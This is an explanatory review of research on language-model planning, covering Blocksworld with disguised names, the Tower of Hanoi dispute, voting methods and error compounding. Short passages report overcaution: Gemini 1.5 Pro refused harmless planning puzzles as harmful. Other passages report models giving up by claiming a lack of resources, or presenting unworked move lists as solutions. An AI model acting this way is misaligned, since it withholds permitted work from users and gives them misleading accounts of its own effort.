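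In an early study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 with the ordinary names, one when misleading words replaced them and none when random strings did. They concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change".

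Although one bad step makes a whole plan count as a failure, the scores near zero are unlikely to conceal plans that were almost right. In another experiment, the researchers passed GPT-4's plans to LPG, a program that repairs faulty plans. For ordinary problems, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one. For Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 steps with GPT-4's plan, so the plan was no help. Even with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checking program, GPT-4 corrected only 5 of 50 failed plans in Mystery Blocksworld, compared with 41 of 50 under the ordinary names.

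Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued more generally, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, though they can usefully suggest plans for other programs to check. The newer models of the time showed the same pattern. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones.

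Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that because a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, it "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". This is a good argument about a single forward pass but a poor one about a model that writes out its reasoning. They addressed visible reasoning in a footnote, saying that prompting or training a model to reason in steps changes the original prompt or training.

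### Reasoning models and misleading words

The first reasoning models broke the pattern within months. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% when misleading words replaced the meaningful names, and 37.3% when random strings did. The last two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the random-string version also described the problems in a formal planning language instead of English. They called o1 an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to earlier models, which they saw as approximate retrievers.

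Part of the remaining gap came from models not trying to solve the problems. In a separate run, o1-preview declared 11.5% of solvable random-string problems impossible, a mistake it never made with the ordinary names. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld questions because it classed them as harmful. This refusal has nothing to do with planning. It shows a weakness in the original inference, because the misleading words add a new obstacle as well as removing the help that familiar names give.

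In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the same 300 four-block problems with the names replaced in 15 different ways. The model solved 96% of the problems with their ordinary names, but only 5% to 47% with the replacements, depending on the words used. It did worst when the new words suggested natural opposites, such as "open" and "close", or belonged together in some other activity, such as gardening. Incoherent mixtures of words caused less trouble. This variation suggests that the replacement words themselves caused some of the failures, beyond the loss of familiar names.

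Because QwQ-32B is open, researchers could also record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. As the model reasoned, its activations for "attack", which stood for "pick up", became more like those for the word that stood for "pick up" in another renamed version of the problem. This continued for about 7,000 tokens, while the activations for different actions became less alike. The model appeared to be forming a representation of each action that no longer depended on the action's name.

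To test whether these codes affected the model's output, they used a form of activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. They replaced the model's activations for the action names with codes averaged over all the disguises. The model solved more problems when each action got its own code than when the codes were shuffled among the actions. In another experiment, they blended the codes from successful attempts into the early reasoning on new problems. Accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points for some disguises, though the average gain was smaller. Even random numbers helped when put into the early layers, presumably because they weakened the misleading meanings.

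These experiments are evidence against pure retrieval of familiar plans. They also complicate the explanation of older models' failures. The base model behind QwQ-32B solves none of the disguised problems by itself, but when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning, its activations changed in much the same way as QwQ-32B's. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that language models in general can attach new meanings to words in this way, and that reasoning models differ because they write enough text to use this ability. However, relabelling actions is only part of planning, and blending the codes into the base model did not noticeably improve its performance.

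### 360 new tasks

All of these problems are small, and *PlanBench* has been public for years. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) addressed both concerns with 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks, while those in *PlanBench* have at most five. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations.

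| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, best classical planner | 234 | 234 | none |

GPT-4.1, the only non-reasoning model in the table, behaves as the retrieval argument predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini came within three tasks of the best classical planner and beat the other two planners, which solved 227 and 204 tasks.

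Gemini 3 Pro's loss of 14 tasks could be luck. If we treat all the attempts as independent, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the names had no effect. Scores in individual domains fluctuate, and it solved four more Blocksworld tasks with the meaningful names removed than with the ordinary names. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are far too large to be luck.

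Retrieval could still explain some of these results, because models sometimes recognised the original domain without its meaningful names and could then draw on what they had learned about it. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) and Transport from the structure of the rules alone. QwQ-32B also identified the random-string version of Blocksworld, which it solved with about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

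Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified the other four domains, which involve making sandwiches, running a lift, driving planetary rovers and collecting spanners. If its score had depended on recognising the domains, it should have lost the most in these four. It solved 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks in them, going from 141 to 134 in total. In the domains it did recognise, it went from 104 to 97, also a loss of seven. A model may recognise a domain without writing that it does, but the scores give no evidence that recognition made the difference.

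In Blocksworld, the model often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch. This works for any number of blocks and needs almost no search, though the model still has to keep track of the blocks, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, by contrast, one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the 45 Sokoban tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 with ordinary names and 14 with disguised ones, so the names clearly weren't what limited it. The evidence that such models can carry out a general procedure on unfamiliar symbols is therefore stronger than the evidence that they search well.

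Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning searches poorly because it picks whatever looks best at each moment and commits too early. They base this on tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, on questions that require following links through a database of facts, so it is weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On *PlanBench* itself, the gap has nearly closed for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four of the benchmark's problem sets, two of them disguised. Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of the problems without help, with almost no variation between the sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help, which may be another effect of its default setting, which switches reasoning off.

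### Changing the names a few at a time

An October 2026 experiment seems to point the other way. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced a growing share of the action and relation names in 40 small Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. The share of problems solved fell from 67.5% with the original names to 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 37.5% with three quarters replaced. It was 40% with every name replaced.

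Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model that is not a reasoning model. They make no claim about the leading models of 2026, and their result doesn't conflict with that of Corrêa and colleagues. Their result fits the older pattern in a milder form. The model kept more than half of its successes when the problems were fully disguised, although many of the problems were very easy. Half the problems in the pool from which the 40 came could be solved in four steps or fewer.

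They attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary, since the problems themselves never changed. That is correct but incomplete, because poor interpretation can cause failures in several ways. The model never declined to answer, and its extra failures were malformed or illegal actions. An action counted as a failure if its name came from outside the disguised version, even if it was the right action under its original name. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model that made this mistake, starting in the disguised vocabulary and then reverting to the original Blocksworld terms. Translating any original names into the disguised ones before checking the plans would show how many of the failures came from this mistake.

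Debnath and colleagues also capped the model's output at 2,048 tokens, a low limit for these problems. QwQ-32B used an average of 3,633 tokens on ordinary Blocksworld problems and 16,186 on disguised ones.

The figures are also rough because they come from 40 problems. In another of their tests, which used a separate set of problems for each version, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of the disguised ones. They say they can't explain this.

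### Whether the early claim was wrong

The claim that language models can't plan combined an observation about the models of 2022 to 2024 with a theory about why they failed. The observation has held up well. GPT-4 relied heavily on the familiar names when it solved Blocksworld problems, and GPT-4.1 did the same two years later.

The theory that all models of this type share a limit on planning has not held up. QwQ-32B has the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and both produce one token at a time with a constant amount of computation per token. Such a limit would have held both back, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 38% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones, while QwQ-32B solved 96% and 35%. The models differ in their training and in how much visible reasoning they produce.

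It is harder to say whether the older models had no planning procedure or had a weak one that failed when the names were disguised. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a plain example, and 54 when the example included the state after every action. The higher score is still just 9%, but a model that could only retrieve plans by their familiar names should not have improved at all.

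The retrieval theory could still be defended with Kambhampati's argument that further training on planning problems merely turns planning into retrieval from memory. But if any success that follows training counts as retrieval, no score could count against the theory. A more useful version is that models retrieve general strategies, such as taking all the towers apart first. They should then fail in a domain for which nobody has published a strategy. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test that, because all eight of their domains were public.

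The gap that remains for models such as GPT-5 shows that meaningful names still help them, but not that they rely mainly on them. By the p^n formula, if every plan had 200 steps, a drop in accuracy per step from 99.72% to 99.57% would be enough to lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 42%. Disguised problems also use up more of the available computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for them and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

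Raising that limit would show how many of the failures come from running out of room. Another test would let the model give the random strings meaningful names before planning. If its score recovered, the problem would be in handling the strings, and the planning procedure would be intact. Results will also depend on which replacement names researchers pick, as the spread from 5% to 47% for QwQ-32B showed. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) trains one language model to invent vocabulary that damages another's plans as much as possible. A low score on that vocabulary would measure how badly words can mislead a model, not how well it plans when the words mean nothing.

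## The Tower of Hanoi puzzle

Like Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi can be solved by a simple method that requires little search, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that language models fail at the puzzle beyond a certain number of disks. The report started a public dispute about whether the models reason at all.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

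Anyone who can move N − 1 disks can also move N. They move the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. The same method moves the smaller stack, and so on down to a single disk. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move from the first peg to the third until all the others are on the middle one.

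A rule without recursion produces the same moves. On every other move, starting with the first, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, treating the pegs as a circle. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On the remaining moves, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A solver who knows this rule needs only the current position and the previous move to choose the next one.

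The table shows how quickly the task grows, assuming each move takes ten tokens to write. The last column applies the p^n formula to step accuracy, the probability that a model gets a single move right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Step accuracy for an even chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 99.93% |
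| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 99.983% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 99.998% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | 99.99993% |

### Apple's tests

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, a form of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping along a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

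They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without visible reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

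On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they failed, they began to write less, even though most of their token budget was unused. Adding the recursive algorithm to the prompt made no real difference.

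Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". They took the models' shrinking effort as a sign of an inherent limit on how reasoning scales. They took the fact that giving models the algorithm didn't help as a sign that models struggle to execute logical steps as well as to find a solution. They also suggested that models did worse on River Crossing because the web contains fewer examples of it. They did not claim that the models can't reason at all, and they described their puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

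Supplying the algorithm may not have helped because the models already knew it. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that supplying an algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, and that puzzle's solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backs up after a dead end, so a model following it step by step still has to do a long search for the right moves. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm does determine every move, and the models' failure to benefit from it is consistent with their knowing the method but being unable to carry it out for long.

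### Running out of room or giving up

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. In it, Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the models had run out of tokens. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The revised Apple paper accordingly leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

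This objection can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen originally calculated the limit as six or seven disks by assuming that a model rewrites the whole list after every move. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that models fail well before they reach the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move comes early, typically around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. A model that had only run out of tokens would have made correct moves until its output stopped.

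Lawsen also argues that models choose to stop. During a replication, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On puzzles with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has also stated that the full solution needs too many tokens, given the correct algorithm, and then written a wrong list of moves without working it out. This would reconcile the two sides' observations, since a model that has stopped working out the moves can still produce a list with an early mistake.

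Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how common this is. They gave six models puzzles with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models read the reasoning. They counted a failure as giving up if the model abandoned the task because it supposedly lacked the resources, and as a failed attempt if it tried and produced a wrong solution.

| Model | Share of failures from giving up |
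|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top are the reasoning models that Apple studied most closely. Giving up therefore probably explains much of their shrinking effort, and it is a more ordinary explanation than an inherent limit on reasoning. It doesn't explain the collapse in general, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually tried and still failed.

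A model that gives up might have failed even if it had continued. To address this, Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length. This reduced how often the model gave up by more than half. It also improved accuracy more than training on all correct solutions did, so extra practice at the puzzle doesn't fully explain the gain. The model could apparently have solved at least some of the puzzles it had abandoned.

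### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen also found a plain error in the River Crossing test. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people. These puzzles have no solution, but Apple counted every attempt as a failure. The revised paper drops these cases. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their conclusion still holds because the models they tested mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

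*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, which can get at most three pairs across. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

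With a four-person boat, the model can presumably repeat one simple routine, while the smaller boat allows very few valid sequences. Either way, a model that can write 200 correct moves has no general inability to produce long solutions. The result also weakens the explanation that River Crossing is hard because it is rare on the web, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple didn't test.

### Small errors over many moves

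A fixed error rate per step produces a sudden collapse that looks like the point at which a model's method stops working. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy dropped abruptly. They hypothesized that genuine algorithmic reasoning should degrade gradually while pattern matching should collapse, so they took the drop as evidence of brittle heuristics. But their own description of the Tower of Hanoi includes the p^n formula and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. They overlook the implication that algorithmic reasoning should also fail abruptly on this puzzle, so the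 shape of the accuracy curve can't distinguish it from pattern matching.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model still collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This shows that random sampling isn't the main cause. Accumulating errors could still be the cause, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

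A fixed error rate doesn't fit Apple's results perfectly, however. A model that solves 95% of puzzles with five disks has a step accuracy of about 99.8%. At that accuracy, it would solve 66% with eight disks and 18% with ten, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to about zero at eight. A first error around move 40 or 50 suggests a step accuracy nearer 98%, so the model made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles. When *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied only the number of moves requested, accuracy did follow the curve expected from accumulating small errors.

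A model may make the extra mistakes because positions with more disks are harder to handle, because it loses track in a long text, or because it stops working out its moves. Researchers can start to separate these causes by giving the model the puzzle in pieces.

### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks, and they concluded that the puzzle's structure, rather than the length of the output, causes the difficulty.

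The test rules out the output limit as the main cause for this model, but errors can still accumulate, because one bad move in any of the pieces ruins the solution. The model also has the added task of working out from the position alone where it is in the solution. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to struggle at only four disks. They made few illegal moves but got stuck in endless loops.

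In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 attempt the puzzle one move at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position. Both models' performance collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they also got caught in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position continued the same way as before about 40% of the time.

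Su and colleagues infer that the models follow fixed patterns instead of reasoning. They ran each setting only once, and the earlier moves stayed in the context, where they may have encouraged repetition. Their result is still better evidence of a missing procedure than the collapse Apple reported, because the tool kept track of the disks and the model only had to choose the next move. A general method for choosing it works from any legal position, which is to find the largest disk that isn't yet on the third peg and clear the smaller disks out of its way. A model that can only reproduce the standard solution from the beginning would do fairly well in a single pass but fail to recover from a wrong move, which is roughly what happened.

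### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a system built around gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, solved the puzzle with 20 disks (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The system called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with a move and the resulting position.

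For each move, a program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, then passed the winning position to the next call. It threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

The voting explains how an imperfect model can do this. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with one another. If an answer wins once it leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

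1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

The model got around one move in a thousand wrong (p = 0.999). When an answer needs a three-vote lead to win (k = 3), the winning answer is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole run has a 99.9% chance of being flawless. Without voting, that chance would be effectively zero. If p were 0.99, the same three-vote lead would give only about a 34% chance.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were harder to settle, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

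They also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This held for several models, including o3-mini, one of the models whose accuracy had collapsed in Apple's tests. Positions with more disks are therefore not noticeably harder when a model has the strategy and handles them one at a time. The extra mistakes on Apple's larger puzzles more likely came from producing the whole solution in one attempt.

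The system as a whole produced the million-move solution. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the program split up the task, carried the position forward and filtered out mistakes. The full list of moves would not have fit in a single call to gpt-4.1-mini. The model contributed the ability to apply a stated rule to a given position, which it did correctly about 999 times out of 1,000. Losing track in a long text is an auxiliary factor if the test is meant to measure that ability, but it is the failure the test should detect if the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure by itself.

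Su and colleagues also asked for one move at a time and showed the position, yet their models got lost. Meyerson and colleagues added the strategy, left out the history and used voting. Adding only the strategy to Su's test would show whether the models failed mainly because they lacked a way to choose the next move.

### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this condition holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not always for Checker Jumping. They gave models the optimal strategy for each puzzle and asked for one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

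With voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping in 100% of runs with 14 checkers of each colour, 0% with 15 and 96% with 16. A single bad position can make a model fail at one size and succeed at a larger one. Shojaee and colleagues had noticed a similar irregularity in the Tower of Hanoi, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. They took this as a sign that models apply their strategies inconsistently, but the Checker Jumping result shows that one specific weakness can make a model look inconsistent.

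The models mostly chose the right move but miscopied the board, so that weakness had little to do with strategy. In long rows of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Disks in the Tower of Hanoi have different numbers, so the problem doesn't arise there. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, which would be a good way to test whether the format causes the errors.

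Their own remedy was to have the model write eight steps ahead from both the current position and the one before it, then vote on the overlapping predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour from 0% to 76%, and GPT-5.2's with 15 from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two steps earlier. So even an error that survives repeated voting can depend on where the model starts, and doesn't prove that the model can't do the step.

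### Knowing the method, carrying it out and choosing a tool

When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose accuracy had collapsed at eight disks in Apple's test. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a textbook exercise.

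For the same reason, it is modest evidence that the models understand the method. A model could have memorised the program. Asking for a program that solves the puzzle with the disks initially scattered over the three pegs would be a harder test of whether a model understands why the method works.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting models use programs would defeat the purpose, just as a maths teacher learns little about students who do their integrals with software. This is a fair defence of testing execution by hand. It doesn't support a conclusion about generalizable reasoning in general, because a model can produce a correct general method and still be unable to write out 1,023 moves. A correct program also doesn't show that the model can follow it. GPT-5.4 had the same gap on job-shop problems, which it could handle only with a solver.

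Using a tool well also requires deciding when to use it and noticing when the result is wrong. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan tested this on River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini failed on solvable puzzles and sometimes declared them logically impossible. With access to Python, it first tried a flawed plan on a puzzle with 20 pairs, found the flaw by simulating the plan, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model also given Python, started with a flawed plan too, but ran it without checking and presented an invalid solution.

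Khan and colleagues conclude that Apple's tests measured the effects of a restrictive interface rather than a limit on reasoning. A few conversations with two models are too little evidence for that conclusion. Both models could run code, but only o4-mini used it to discover that its plan was wrong, so GPT-4o's failure counts against the idea that the interface was the only obstacle.

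## Keeping a running total over many steps

A model that makes a wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi may have chosen badly or lost track of the disks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need to choose by telling models which numbers to add and where to find them. The models only had to carry out the instructions.

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to the total so far and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. If the next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39. Each run uses new random numbers, so no model can have memorised the answers.

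Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They think the models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests failed at execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. One early mistake therefore doesn't make every later step an error. Task accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of runs in which the model has made no mistakes so far.

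### Horizon length

Horizon length is the number of steps a model completes without error with a stated probability, s. By the p^n formula, the chance of H flawless steps is p^H, provided that errors are independent and the model never corrects one. Setting this equal to s and taking logarithms gives

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5. At a step accuracy of 99%, the horizon is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693 steps. When accuracy is high, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

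Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though it looks like the end of progress on a test of single steps. This explains the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues connect it to a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. METR measured length by how long the tasks take people. By the formula, two such doublings would only require the error rate per step to halve twice, from 1% to 0.25%.

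The formula can overestimate accuracy on tasks whose steps interact. *h1* (2025) tested a model on sequences of school maths problems. The model solved 83% of single problems, so the formula predicts that it would solve 47% of four-problem sequences. It solved 6.7%, and 15.6% after training on sequences of three. *h1* concludes that long tasks require abilities that accuracy on single problems doesn't measure.

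### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same algebra on a slide for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He concluded that models that write one token after another are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

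*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but says the conclusion also assumes that errors are independent and that nothing can undo them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). The assumption that errors can't be undone is even harder to defend for a model that reasons before it answers. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that such a model can write down a wrong estimate, notice the mistake and still give the right answer.

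Correcting errors can make a large difference even if it doesn't change the shape of the curve. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong but the model corrects nine out of ten mistakes. The effective error rate is then 0.1%, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. Accuracy still approaches zero, but possibly only for tasks much longer than anyone needs. The voting system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks worked this way. We therefore can't conclude from LeCun's formula that language models are doomed until someone has measured how often they make errors and how often they correct them.

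### Near-perfect steps and short runs

Sinha and colleagues first tested four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion). Each turn contained a single word, and the models had to reply without visible reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

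A horizon of 15 steps corresponds to an average step accuracy of 95.5%. At 99%, Qwen3-32B would have had a horizon of 69 turns, so its near-perfect accuracy at the start poorly predicted its accuracy a few turns later.

Larger models kept the total correct for more steps, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size, though three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. The prompt supplies all the knowledge the task needs, so the common explanation that larger models do better because they know more doesn't seem to apply. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. To imitate this, they sampled several answers from Gemma 3 12B at each turn and took a majority vote. This helped only slightly, probably because the model made many of the same mistakes in each sample.

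To find the weak point, they also tested the parts of the task separately. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers but had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. It was lower still when they also had to look up the numbers. The models could therefore do both operations but couldn't reliably combine them while keeping track of the total.

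Much of this difficulty came from having to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All of these models could handle two words per turn with visible reasoning, but none could without it. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out the addition anyway, replying with something like "39 + 51 = 90" when only the total was allowed. Such replies counted as errors even if the sum was right.

### Mistakes in the conversation

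Step accuracy fell as the conversations continued, possibly because longer text is harder to use. The model's own mistakes also accumulate in the conversation, and their presence might make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of text length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's replies before turn 100 with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of wrong replies. The number of turns was the same in each case, so the extra loss came from the errors.

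Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples, so a conversation full of wrong totals may lead it to produce more of them.

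*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this feedback with a simple equation. If the error rate is q when the history contains no errors, and each earlier error adds k, the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + k)^(t − 1). For example, if q is 1% and each earlier error adds two percentage points, the rate reaches 2.6% by step 50 and 7.1% by step 100. The equation is only a rough illustration, not a fit to data.

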